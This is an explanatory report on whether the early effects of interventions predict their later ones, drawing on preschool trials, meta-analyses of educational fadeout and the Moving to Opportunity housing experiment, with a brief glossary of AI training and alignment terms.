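# Do short-run effects of interventions predict long-run effects? Evidence and lessons for AI strategy

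## What it means for an early effect to predict a later one

An intervention is any deliberate attempt to change an outcome, such as a preschool, a drug, a cash grant, a law, or a method of training an AI model. People usually judge interventions within months or a few years, but often care about results that come decades later. A preschool's sponsors may hope to raise adult earnings, for example, while its first evaluation measures how well children know their letters and can count. Economists, psychologists and medical researchers have therefore asked how well an intervention's short-run effect (the difference it has made by its end or soon after) predicts its long-run effect (the difference it has made many years later). The answer depends a good deal on what "effect" and "predict" mean.

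### Effects, control groups and standard deviations

Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who take a job-training course have work a year later. That figure is an outcome. The effect of the course is that figure minus the share who would have had work anyway, which nobody can observe directly because the same people cannot both take the course and skip it. In a randomised trial, researchers therefore assign applicants by chance to the course (the treatment group) or to no course (the control group). The two groups are then alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, so the control group's employment rate estimates what the treatment group's would have been without the course. If 55 per cent of the control group have work a year later, the course had an effect of 5 percentage points.

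Agencies that mistake outcomes for effects can misjudge their programmes. They commonly judge job-training programmes by short-run employment and earnings figures. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) checked these figures using data from an American job-training experiment. The figures did not predict long-run effects, and in some cases better figures went with smaller long-run effects.

Trials measure different things, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies across people. On an IQ test with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An effect of 0.20 SD on that test is 3 points, which would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Effects that look small in SD can still matter. For college enrolment, Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions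 and Life Course Development*, equate 0.05 SD with a difference of roughly 3 percentage points.

Chance in the lottery also affects every estimate. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and call a result statistically significant when the range excludes zero. A small trial has a wide range, so its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

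An effect is a difference between two groups, so it can shrink even while both improve. *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2020) describes a preschool mathematics curriculum, Building Blocks, that researchers randomly assigned among 30 American schools. Pupils taught with it finished preschool 0.63 standard deviations ahead of the control group. About 40 per cent of that lead remained at the end of first grade, and almost none by fourth grade. Both groups kept learning, but the control group learned faster.

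Some education researchers call this "catch-up" and count it as good news. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) disagree, with good reason. The control children show where the treated children would have been without the programme, so once the gap closes, the treated children are where they would have been anyway. This argument fails if the programme also helped the control group, for example through classmates. But in a review of attempts to raise IQ, the psychologist John Protzko found that after the programmes ended, the treated children's scores fell and the control children's scores did not rise.

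### Five courses an effect can take

The invented figures below, in SD, follow five programmes for fifteen years.

| Course | At the end | After 2 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Growing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Fading | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Delayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Reversed | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.10 |

The persistence rate is the share of an early effect that remains later. For the fading programme, it is 38 per cent after two years and about 13 per cent after fifteen. A programme can be worthwhile despite fadeout, the shrinking of an effect after the intervention ends. *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics* (Bouguen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a poor household that spends a grant on a motorcycle and uses it as a taxi until it falls apart. A survey after that would find no effect,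 even though the family may have eaten better for years.

Effects can also grow over time, though this is rarer. 3ie, an organisation that promotes evaluations of development programmes, cites a scheme in West Bengal that gave very poor households assets, training and support with daily consumption. The scheme's effects grew between the third year and the tenth.

An effect can change sign in either direction. Schooling, for example, can lower earnings at first and raise them later. Scholarship winners may earn less than the control group at age 20 because they are still studying, but more at 35. Bouguen and colleagues point out that an estimate made while many participants are still in school can get the sign of the long-run effect on earnings wrong.

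Delayed effects call for the most caution, since they can be artefacts of measurement. In a hypothetical case from Hart and colleagues, a programme's effect on test scores falls from 0.20 SD to a statistically insignificant 0.02 SD, but years later its pupils enrol in college at a rate 3 percentage points higher, a significant difference. A small, steady effect would explain these figures just as well as one that disappeared and returned, because the enrolment gain is equivalent to 0.05 SD, well within the margin of error around 0.02 SD.

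All of these patterns occur in medicine. In *Assessment of Long-term Follow-up of Randomized Trial Participants*, Fitzpatrick, Perrier and colleagues (2018) collected trials whose participants were later traced through sources such as death registers and hospital records, for a median of eight extra years. Of 155 analyses, 53 showed a significant benefit both during the trial and afterwards, 21 showed one only afterwards, and in 12 an early benefit was no longer significant. Significant harms appeared in 16, and in 14 of those the original trial had not detected them. Some of the effects found only later may not have been delayed. Fifteen of the 21 late benefits were for a different outcome from the original trial's, and longer follow-up also records more deaths and illnesses, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

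### Four senses of "predicts"

Somebody who claims that early effects predict late ones may mean that the late effect has the same sign: what helped early still helps. They may mean that programmes keep their ranking, so that the best early performer is the best late performer. A third claim concerns a slope. Plot each programme as a point, early effect along the bottom and late effect up the side, and draw the best-fitting straight line:

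late effect = *a* + *b* × early effect

Here *b* is the slope, the extra late effect that goes with each extra unit of early effect, and *a* is the expected late effect of a programme with no measured early effect. The strongest claim is that one can accurately forecast the size of the late effect.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. The next table shows one set of early effects for four invented programmes, followed by four possible sets of later effects, again in SD.

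| Programme | Early effect | Even fading | Shared harm | Levelling | One outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Mentoring | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Home visits | 0.30 | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Preschool | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| *Slope* | | *0.2* | *0.5* | *−0.1* | *0.4* |

Under even fading, the early and later effects have the same signs and ranking, and the slope is positive. A forecaster who expected the effects to last would predict later effects five times their actual size, but one who knew from older programmes that a fifth of the effect survives would be exactly right. Under shared harm, the ranking is also perfect and the slope is steeper, but every programme ends up hurting people, so a funder who picked the programme with the best early effect would have picked the least harmful one.

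Under levelling, every early effect has the same sign as the later one, but the programme with the largest early effect has the smallest late effect. A forecaster who guessed 0.10 for every programme, without looking at the early results, would still never be off by more than 0.02. Accurate forecasts therefore don't prove that the early effects carried any information about the later ones.

In the last column, the slope of 0.4 depends entirely on preschool. Without it, the slope among the other three is −0.2. Hart and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data from 29 childhood programmes, with adult outcomes measured on average about 14 years after the programmes ended. The slope was 0.13, and it dropped to 0.04 when they left out the Perry Preschool Project, a famous experiment from the 1960s. Neither slope was statistically distinguishable from zero.

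Early effects predict later ones much better over short horizons. Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, found that the size of a mathematics programme's effect when the programme ended strongly predicted its effect one year later. A claim that early effects predict later ones should therefore specify the number of years between them.

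Which sense of prediction matters depends on the decision. A funder choosing one of several programmes needs to know how their long-run effects rank. If the funder is deciding whether to fund any of them, it needs to know the sign of each long-run effect, and the size accurately enough to compare the benefit with the cost.

### Why the evidence is thin

Testing any of these claims requires interventions whose short-run and long-run effects have both been measured, and there are few. *Long-run outcomes* reports that J-PAL's network of researchers has run over a thousand randomised evaluations of social programmes, the vast majority with estimates covering a few months to a few years. Hart and colleagues screened 7,201 abstracts and found 25 usable studies. Bouguen and colleagues could list only 14 trials of cash transfers, scholarships and child health programmes in poor countries with results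 after roughly a decade. They also searched 170 publications on cash transfers for trials that researchers could still follow up, and 18 qualified.

Medicine has more trials, but few follow participants for long. *Post-trial follow-up methodology in large randomised controlled trials* (Llewellyn-Bennett, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) searched more than 57,000 papers and found 65 large trials that tracked participants after the scheduled end, for a median of 4.5 years. Long follow-up is rare partly because it can be expensive. Tracing a participant can cost well under a pound a year where good registers exist, but one trial that relied on clinic visits and telephone calls spent more than 500 dollars per participant.

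The trials that get a long follow-up may also be unusual, because funders like to return to programmes that seemed to succeed. This selection hides delayed effects in programmes that seemed to fail at first. It also exaggerates fadeout. Some early effects look large partly by chance, so later estimates would tend to fall even if the true effect stayed the same. Bouguen and colleagues therefore advise against following up only the trials with good early results. They also worry about the "file drawer" problem, in which disappointing follow-ups go unpublished.

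Hart and colleagues checked for selection among childhood programmes, and the result is fairly reassuring. Early effects averaged 0.15 SD in trials with adult follow-up, slightly below the 0.20 SD in a broader collection of education trials. However, there was a hint of selection within the trials, since the outcomes that researchers measured again had larger early effects than the rest.

Long-run studies also lose participants, who move, change their names, refuse to take part or die. In the 14 trials that Bouguen and colleagues list, the losses range from under 1 per cent to 49 per cent. Losses do the most damage when they differ between the groups, because they undo the balance that random assignment created. In a Jamaican trial of home visits to growth-stunted toddlers, researchers looked for the participants some twenty years later and found 14 of the 23 who had emigrated. Emigrants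 earned much more than those who stayed, and the treatment group was over-represented among the 14, which could have inflated the estimated gain in earnings.

A study can also lose its control group, because governments often promise that group the same programme later. In Mexico's PROGRESA, which paid poor families whose children attended school and clinics, the control villages joined after 18 months. Any later comparison between the villages measures the effect of joining 18 months earlier, which is probably smaller than the effect of having the programme at all.

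Another limit would remain even with unlimited funding, because a thirty-year result is always about a programme designed thirty years ago. The childhood programmes in Hart and colleagues' sample started, on average, in 1991.

### Surrogates

To avoid waiting for the long-run outcome, researchers look for a surrogate, an early, measurable outcome that can stand in for the later one that matters. The economist David Rhys Bernard explains the idea with the example of cancer surgery. Doctors first measure how the operation changes the size of the tumour. They then use other patients' records to estimate how death rates vary with tumour size. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the operation's effect on survival, years before the survival data are available.

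Social programmes rarely work through a single channel like this. *The Surrogate Index* (2019), by Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang, describes a method for combining several early outcomes, such as test scores and first earnings, into one prediction of a late outcome such as lifetime earnings. The method relies on the surrogacy assumption, which is that the intervention affects the late outcome only through the measured early outcomes. If surgery shrinks the tumour but also damages the heart, a forecast based on tumour size will be too optimistic.

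### Terms from artificial intelligence

Developers build a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, while an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety training uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make a model refuse harmful requests, be honest and follow its developer's rules.

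AI alignment is research on how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, standards and company policies that influence how people build and use AI systems.

Both fields produce interventions with early and late effects, but they differ in how easy it is to find a control group. A developer can copy a model and give safety training to only one of the copies, which is a cleaner comparison than any lottery among people. Researchers studying a law can't copy the country, so they have to compare it with a similar country or with its own trend before the law. That comparison becomes less reliable with each year in which other things change.

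## Preschool and school programmes

A school with too few places can allocate them by lottery, which creates a control group. Researchers have followed some of the children in both groups into middle age. The researchers were puzzled to find that in several well-known programmes, the children who got places lost their early lead on tests within a few years but did better than the control group as adults.

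### Perry, STAR and Boston

The best-known case is the Perry Preschool Project, which ran in Ypsilanti, Michigan, from 1962 to 1967. It served children with low IQ scores from very poor families. They started at about three and a half, attended for some 20 months and received home visits. The trial had only about 100 children, including the control group. Those who attended gained in IQ, but their advantage over the control group had shrunk to about zero by third grade, when they were eight or nine. As adults, they earned more, were more often employed and committed fewer crimes than the control group.

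Perry's effect on IQ vanished, but its effects on achievement tests, which cover school subjects, stayed at a meaningful size through childhood and adolescence, according to Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* The adult results are less certain than their reputation suggests. Papers on Perry used between 60 and 120 participants, chose different outcomes and treated boys and girls differently. A researcher who tests twenty outcomes that a programme did not affect will find, on average, one that looks statistically significant.

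The economist Michael Anderson reanalysed Perry and two similar programmes in 2008. According to Hart and colleagues, he found only weak support for the claim that Perry reduced crime among boys, and little sign of the same effect elsewhere. That claimed reduction accounts for much of the programme's estimated return to the public. Perry's effect on an index of many adult outcomes was smaller than its well-known reported effect on crime. The trial was also small. With 100 children, an effect has to reach about 0.4 SD to be statistically significant, so significant results from such a trial tend to be overestimates.

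Project STAR was a much larger experiment on class size in Tennessee's elementary schools. It assigned pupils to classrooms at random, so which pupils got the better teachers was also random. In 2011, Raj Chetty and five co-authors used this to study the effects of a good classroom. The pupils' gains on achievement tests faded, but effects on their adult lives appeared later. But in Hart and colleagues' data, the average effect of being in a small class rather than a large one is close to zero, both at the end of the programme and in adulthood.

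In Boston, families ranked the public preschools they wanted for their four-year-olds, and the city broke ties with random numbers. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*, studied 4,215 children whose places depended on those numbers between 1997 and 2003, and followed them for about twenty years. Attending preschool raised on-time college enrolment by 8 percentage points, from a base of 46 per cent, and high-school graduation by 6 points. It had no detectable effect on state test scores between third and tenth grade, but it reduced suspensions and juvenile incarceration, and improved an index of high-school discipline by 0.17 SD.

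The Boston study gives clearer evidence than Perry because its sample is larger and its college records cover about 99 per cent of applicants, but it has no test scores from the end of preschool. Researchers who tested later cohorts found early gains that had disappeared by elementary school, so Gray-Lobe and colleagues think the earlier cohorts probably followed the same pattern.

### A reversal in Tennessee

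Tennessee's statewide pre-kindergarten programme serves four-year-olds from low-income families. Seventy-nine of its sites had more applicants than places in 2009 and 2010, and a team from Vanderbilt University had them offer places at random. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, followed 2,990 of the applicants through sixth grade, to about age twelve. Among control-group children whose parents were interviewed, 63 per cent had home-based care, and most of the rest went to private centres or to Head Start, the federal preschool programme for poor families.

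The children who attended finished the year well ahead of the control group, especially in early literacy, but most of that lead was gone by the end of kindergarten. In third grade they scored below the control group, significantly in mathematics and science, and by sixth grade they were further behind, including in reading. They also had more disciplinary offences on record, and 11.7 per cent of them were in special education, compared with 8.4 per cent of the children who had not attended.

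Missing data probably don't explain the test-score results. State records still covered 90 per cent of the children in sixth grade, and the results hardly changed when the team filled in the missing scores with statistical estimates. When the team did the same for special education and serious misconduct, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Part of the special-education gap may also exist because schools had an extra year to identify the pre-kindergarten children as needing help, and children usually keep that status for several years.

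Tennessee's programme met nine of the ten standards that a national research institute then used. Its immediate effects compared well with those of more than a dozen other state programmes, so someone choosing between states on early results would have ranked it near the top.

Durkin and colleagues offer some explanations, which they call speculative. One is that adults have to control a class of 20 four-year-olds so closely that the children get little practice controlling themselves. Studies of other kinds of group care have also found more behaviour problems, so the idea is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains the Tennessee results.

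In Boston, flat test scores went together with better behaviour and higher college attendance, whereas in Tennessee both scores and behaviour got worse. Tennessee's sixth-grade results are less encouraging than Boston's school records were, though they don't establish how the Tennessee children will do as adults.

Results can also differ between cohorts. David Deming compared siblings born between 1976 and 1986 and found that those who had attended Head Start did better as adults, although their test-score gains had faded. Remy Pages and colleagues followed the same sample for longer and found smaller adult benefits. Among children who attended more recently, they found mostly negative effects. Sibling comparisons are weaker evidence than a lottery, because parents may have had reasons for sending one child and not another.

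### Twenty-nine programmes followed into adulthood

With so few trials, a reader can find support for almost any theory. Hart and colleagues therefore collected American trials that tested programmes ending before high school and measured outcomes again after age 18. The 29 programmes include nurses' visits to expectant mothers, preschools, reading lessons for struggling pupils, charter middle schools and courses meant to keep teenagers off drugs. The trials measured 179 effects at the end of the programmes and 497 in adulthood. Of the adult outcomes, 28 per cent concern substance use, 23 per cent education and only 10 per cent employment.

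The team averaged all of a programme's effects at each point in time, then averaged across programmes. The table shows the results in SD under two weightings. The first gives more weight to programmes with precise estimates, which are mostly the large trials, and the second weights every programme equally.

| Time of measurement | Programmes | Weighted by precision | All programmes equal |
|---|---|---|---|
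| End of programme | 29 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 6 to 12 months later | 18 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1 to 2 years later | 13 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Adulthood | 29 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Hart and colleagues prefer the precision-weighted figures. In these, the early effect falls by half within a year and then levels off, and the adult effect is about as large as the effect that remained after two years. The average does not show the pattern people associate with Perry, in which an effect disappears and then returns at full strength. The last column shows hardly any fadeout. Different programmes reported at different times, so neither column follows a fixed group of programmes, but the gap between the columns shows that small trials reported larger late effects.

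Small trials may really have worked better, because a team with fifty children can give each of them more attention. Researchers may also have published only the favourable results. Hart and colleagues tested for such bias in several ways, and the evidence was mixed. Findings just past the threshold for statistical significance were not unusually common, as they would be if researchers had nudged their results over it. But the less precise adult estimates were significantly larger. A correction that estimates what a perfectly precise trial would find cut the averages by roughly 40 to 90 per cent, though this method is known to underestimate real effects. Two versions of another model gave opposite answers on whether the published adult effects were too large or too small. Hart and colleagues concluded that there was no egregious bias, which seems fair, but the average adult effect could still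 be below 0.04 SD.

The central question is whether programmes with larger early effects also had larger adult effects. The best-fitting line has the slope of 0.13 mentioned earlier and an intercept of 0.03. For a programme with an early effect of 0.20 SD, it gives

0.03 + 0.13 × 0.20 = 0.056 SD

or a little over 3 percentage points of college enrolment. A programme with no early effect gets a forecast of 0.03, and one with an early effect of 0.40 gets 0.082. Without Perry, the lower slope of 0.04 and an intercept of 0.04 put the same programme at 0.048. If every programme counts equally, the slope is 0.15 and the intercept 0.09, and the forecast doubles to 0.12. For a typical programme, then, the forecast depends more on how one weights the old trials than on the new programme's early result.

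The slope is very uncertain. Its p-value is 0.30, meaning that if early and adult effects were unrelated, chance would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 30 per cent of the time. The data are consistent with slopes from roughly −0.1 to 0.4. That range excludes a one-for-one relationship, in which an early lead of 0.20 SD lasts undiminished into adulthood, but it includes slopes large enough to be useful. With a slope of 0.4, a programme with an early effect of 0.20 SD would beat one with no early effect by 0.08 SD in adulthood, or about 5 percentage points of college enrolment. With a slope of zero, the early results would not help a funder choose between the two.

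The result does not prove that early effects are uninformative, for two further reasons. First, random error in the early measurements flattens the slope and raises the intercept, so the true relationship may be steeper. Second, in the precision-weighted analysis, the programmes' average adult effects varied no more than would be expected by chance. If nearly all programmes have average adult effects between 0.00 and 0.09 SD, as Hart and colleagues estimate, any early measure has little variation to predict. Some of the variation that funders care about may have been lost by averaging different outcomes, such as Perry's crime figures with its school results, or a drug course's effects on drinking with its effects on grades.

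Narrower comparisons provide weak evidence for this. Among the 12 programmes that reported high-school completion, the slope was 0.36, which was also not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Larger early effects on cognitive skills were associated with larger adult effects (a slope of 0.16), while early effects on social and emotional skills were not (−0.06). The difference between those two slopes was not statistically significant.

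Results measured a year or two after a programme ends seem to predict adult effects better than results measured at the end. In the 13 programmes with both, the later results predicted adult effects with a slope of 0.94, against 0.24 for the end-of-programme results. Eight programmes had outcomes that researchers measured the same way each time. For those outcomes alone, the slope was 0.71 and no longer significant. The finding needs further study because it rests on so few programmes, but it suggests that a second measurement after a year or two could be far more useful than a more exact first one.

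### How much survives the first year

Many more trials have followed children for a year than for twenty. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) analysed 87 interventions for which researchers had used the same measure at the end of the programme and again later. The average effect fell from 0.30 SD to 0.21 after 6 to 12 months and to 0.07 after one to two years. Fewer trials reported the later results, so the two drops aren't strictly comparable.

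Their forecasting line for the first 6 to 12 months has a slope of 0.46 and an intercept of 0.06, so the forecast for an early effect of 0.20 SD is about 0.15 SD. The early result is informative here, since accounting for it reduced the unexplained variation between studies by more than half.

The intercept misleadingly makes small early effects appear to last better than large ones. An early effect of 0.10 gives a forecast of 0.106, which looks like full persistence, while an early effect of 0.60 gives a forecast of 0.336, which looks like heavy fadeout. Programmes for older children and programmes for social skills had smaller early effects, and their effects seemed to last better. This is not evidence that all of the early effect would last if a funder made it larger.

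Watts and colleagues tried to predict which programmes' effects would persist. They tested twelve features, including the children's age, the length of the programme, whether it involved parents and which skills it taught. Two looked promising. Effects persisted at a rate of 33 per cent in early-childhood programmes and 56 per cent in programmes for older children. The rate was 15 per cent in programmes that targeted both cognitive and social skills and 49 per cent in narrower ones. But testing twelve features is likely to produce some differences by chance, and neither of these is statistically significant after a strict correction for that. After one to two years, the age difference was reversed.

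Of 199 early effects above 0.20 SD, 37 (19 per cent) had not shrunk a year later. The researchers read through the list and found nothing that these cases had in common.

### Why effects fade, and what might remain

A simple explanation for fadeout is that schools soon teach the other children the same things. There are only 26 letters to learn, so a child who knows them all at four can't stay ahead for long on a test of letter knowledge. Vocabulary and mathematical reasoning have no such limit, but Durkin and colleagues note that preschools rarely concentrate on them and that they are harder to teach.

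*On the mechanisms of fadeout*, a meta-analysis of 677 test-score effects from 42 studies, supports a version of this account. After the programme, the treated children learn more slowly than the control group, apparently because they cannot build on what they were taught. The results are also consistent with parents and schools investing less in the treated children afterwards. There is less support for the idea that the children forget what they learned, and the analysis attributes some of the fadeout, but far from all of it, to statistical artefacts. Slower learning would also explain the falling IQ scores that John Protzko found. IQ tests compare children with others their age, so a child's score falls if they keep learning but do so more slowly than their peers.

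If children can't build on their gains, better schools afterwards might help. The evidence is mixed. Rucker Johnson and Kirabo Jackson found that the effects of Head Start lasted longer for children who went on to better-funded schools. But when Pedro Carneiro and colleagues randomly assigned pupils to classrooms over several years, the benefit of a good teacher faded just as much for pupils whose next teacher was also good. A meta-analysis described in Education Next also found no general advantage from better later schooling. Good teachers often give the most help to pupils who are behind, which would help the control group catch up faster.

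None of this explains why the programmes have any benefits in adulthood. Many economists think they improve self-control, motivation or social skills, which achievement tests miss. Boston's discipline results fit that view, as does a trial of a preschool programme called REDI. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* (2025) reports that earlier gains in social skills and parents' involvement statistically accounted for some of REDI's benefits in high school. That link is a correlation, however, because the trial randomised entry to the programme, not gains in social skills or parents' involvement.

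Two findings suggest that social skills are not the whole explanation. In 2024 Emma Hart and four co-authors pooled 86 trials and found that effects on social and emotional skills shrank by about half in the first year, much like effects on cognitive skills. Also, the cognitive and social effects that researchers measured in childhood for Perry and similar programmes, even when added together, leave much of the adult effects unexplained. Some economists call the unexplained part "social policy dark matter".

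A temporary gain may also give a child access to a lasting opportunity. A pupil who does well at the right moment may get into a better high school and benefit from it even if the original lead fades. Moving to a less poor neighbourhood could work similarly, by changing a child's surroundings for years. KIPP, a network of charter schools, openly aims to create such opportunities, but its average effects in Hart and colleagues' data were near zero both early and late. Boston's preschools provide somewhat better evidence for this explanation. Their pupils were 9 percentage points more likely to take the SAT, a college admission test, although they did no better on state tests. Tennessee's special-education figures suggest that an early programme can also put children on a track that does not help them, if schools classify them as needing special education sooner and the classification lasts.

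Hart and colleagues favour an explanation they call Large Interconnected Network Theory, which does not rely on a single hidden factor. A phonics course may slightly improve a child's vocabulary, enjoyment of reading and relations with teachers, and each of these then affects the others. One of their simulations had four skills. From one period to the next, half of the effect on each skill carried over, and a tenth spread to each of the other three. The table applies those rates to an invented course that raises only phonics, by 0.40 SD.

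| Period | Phonics | Each of the other three skills | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

By period 3, phonics has lost more than four fifths of its gain, but half of the total gain remains, spread thinly across skills. A vocabulary course with the same initial effect would produce nearly the same pattern by then. This would explain why the type of skill predicts so little, and why a broad average taken after a year or two, once the effects have spread, seems to predict adult outcomes better than a test on the last day.

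The theory fits the data well, since the simulations gave adult effects of 0.02 to 0.05 SD and the observed average was 0.04. This is weak confirmation because the researchers chose the simulations' rates, including the share of each childhood gain that reaches adulthood, and other theories are also consistent with a small lasting effect. Hart and colleagues say they did not set out to test the theory, and they urge researchers to register their forecasts before the adult results come in.

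## Families who moved to less poor neighbourhoods

A preschool programme ends after a year or two, but a child whose family moves may live in the new neighbourhood until adulthood. Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment, tested the effects of moving to less poor neighbourhoods. It is the clearest case of a delayed effect in a large trial, because its main economic benefit became apparent only after the official evaluations had finished.

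The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enrolled 4,604 families between 1994 and 1998 in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. All had children and lived in public or subsidised housing in areas where at least 40 per cent of residents were poor. About three quarters received welfare, and a similar share said escaping gangs and drugs was a main reason they wanted to leave.

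A lottery gave some families a voucher towards the rent of a private home and help with finding one. For the first year, they could use the voucher only in areas with a poverty rate below 10 per cent. Other families won an ordinary voucher, which they could use anywhere. The control group got no voucher but could stay in public housing.

Only 48 per cent of the families offered the low-poverty voucher moved with it, so researchers report both the effect of the offer and the effect of moving. The effect of the offer is an average over all the families offered the voucher, including those who did not use it. Dividing it by the share who moved with the voucher gives the effect of moving, provided that the offer had no effect on the other families. For example, if half the families move and the offer raises average earnings by $1,000, moving raises the earnings of those who move by an average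 of $2,000.

### What the official evaluations found

In the first results, from Boston, boys in the low-poverty voucher group had fewer behaviour problems than boys in the control group one to three and a half years after the lottery. *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects* (Kling, Liebman and Katz, 2007) then examined all five cities about five years after the lottery. Adults felt safer, and the offer of a low-poverty voucher improved their mental health by 0.08 SD, but they did not work or earn more than the control group.

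For young people aged 15 to 20, the average effect on an index of health, behaviour and education was only 0.02 SD. Girls gained 0.14 SD, while boys, who smoked more and had more injuries, lost 0.10 SD. The team had planned in advance to look at the sexes separately, but had expected boys to benefit more.

HUD's *The Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation* (2011) reported outcomes 10 to 15 years after the lottery. Adults in the low-poverty voucher group still felt safer, and they had lower rates of extreme obesity, diabetes and psychological distress. Their earnings were no higher. Children's test scores had not improved by the five-year mark or by this later evaluation. The evaluation also found no effect on the earnings of children who had grown up.

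These results disappointed many researchers and officials, who had expected neighbourhoods to matter a great deal. In its summary, *Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program* (2011), HUD suggested that a lack of skills and education might hold these families back more than distance from jobs. It still wanted more affordable housing in low-poverty areas, for safety and health reasons. The Russell Sage Foundation, which had helped fund the evaluation, concluded that housing was "not sufficient alone".

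### What the tax records showed

In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) linked the families to federal tax records up to 2012. They separated children who were under 13 at the time of the lottery from those aged 13 to 18. The table shows the effects of being offered the low-poverty voucher.

| | Under 13 at the lottery | 13 to 18 at the lottery |
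|---|---|---|
| Average age at the lottery | 8.2 | 15.1 |
| Average years of childhood left | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| Control group's yearly earnings, age 24 and over | $11,270 | $15,882 |
| Effect on yearly earnings | +$1,624 | −$967 |
| Control group's college attendance, ages 18 to 20 | 16.5% | 15.6% |
| Effect on college attendance | +2.5 points | −4.3 points |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the older children's loss of earnings. The younger children who actually moved gained $3,477 a year in earnings, or 31 per cent. As adults they also lived in less poor areas, and the women were less likely to be single mothers.

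If the 31 per cent gain lasted for a whole career, it would be worth about $99,000 per child in present value at age eight. The extra tax from a family with two young children would then be $22,400, compared with the $3,783 spent on counselling to help the family move. An official who relied on the 2011 evaluation would not have counted either the gain or the extra tax.

Parents' earnings remained flat even as they spent more years in better neighbourhoods, so for adults the five-year result predicted the long-run result well.

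### Why the earlier evaluations missed it

To find out why earlier researchers had not seen the gains, Chetty and colleagues repeated their analysis with the ages and years those researchers had used. The ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from Chetty and colleagues' published standard errors.

| Children included | Earnings measured | Effect of the offer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
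| Under 13 at the lottery | Age 24 and over, 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | $300 to $2,900 |
| All ages | Age 24 and over, 2008–2012 | +$303 | −$800 to $1,400 |
| Under 13 at the lottery | Age 24 and over, 2008 only | +$1,841 | −$800 to $4,500 |
| All ages | Age 24 and over, 2008 only | −$237 | −$1,700 to $1,200 |
| Under 13 at the lottery | Ages 16 to 21, all years | −$31 | −$500 to $400 |

The average effect across all ages is close to zero because the younger children's gains and the older children's losses nearly cancel. Splitting the children by age would not have solved this problem in 2008, when the data included only 552 members of the younger group who had reached 24. They had all been about ten or older at the lottery, so they included none of the children with the most years left to benefit. Earnings at 16 to 21 showed no effect because the effect emerged only as the children finished their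 education and settled into work. It was still growing at 28, the oldest age examined.

The size of the benefit also seems to have depended on how much childhood remained. When Chetty and colleagues fitted a straight line across all ages, they got

effect of the offer on yearly earnings = $4,823 − $364 × age at the lottery

The line gives a gain of about $1,900 for an eight-year-old, nothing at 13 and a loss of about $1,000 at 16. One explanation combines a benefit from every year spent in a better area, which the team calls an exposure effect, with a one-off cost of leaving friends and familiar surroundings. If the cost is the same at every age and the benefit stops at 18, the line can be rewritten as

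$364 × years of childhood left − $1,729

On those assumptions, a child needs almost five years in the new area to come out ahead.

The experiment can't confirm this explanation because the lottery assigned vouchers, not the ages at which children moved. Moving may do more harm to teenagers, or families with teenagers may differ in other ways. In either case, the finding that vouchers helped younger children more would still hold.

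The economist Chris Blattman compared the turnaround to Perry Preschool's in *When the long term data tell you hope is lost* (2015). The cases look similar, since some early gains in behaviour also faded in Moving to Opportunity before benefits appeared in adulthood. But Perry ended long before its adult benefits appeared, whereas many of the children who moved were still living in better neighbourhoods throughout the years when their test scores were flat.

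### Whether an early measure could have revealed it

Predicting the long-run effects from test scores would have given the wrong answer both at five years and at 10 to 15 years. Teenage behaviour was also misleading. It suggested gains for girls and losses for boys, but among children who were under 13 at the lottery, the offer raised adult earnings by similar amounts for both sexes, $1,679 for men and $1,439 for women. The earliest results did not show which children would benefit either. Older children also committed fewer crimes in the first three years, yet they ended up slightly worse off, which may be a mild sign reversal.

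College attendance was a better predictor of later earnings. Chetty and colleagues gave each child a score equal to the average earnings, at 31, of people who had attended the same college, or no college. Between ages 18 and 20, these scores implied a gain of $687 a year for the younger children and a loss of $883 for the older ones. Both figures have the same sign as the later earnings effects. The older children's is close to the actual −$967, but the younger children's is less than half of the actual $1,624. For a child who moved at eight, however, this measure only becomes available ten years after the move. The results also have to be split by age, because HUD's final evaluation found no significant difference in enrolment between the groups overall.

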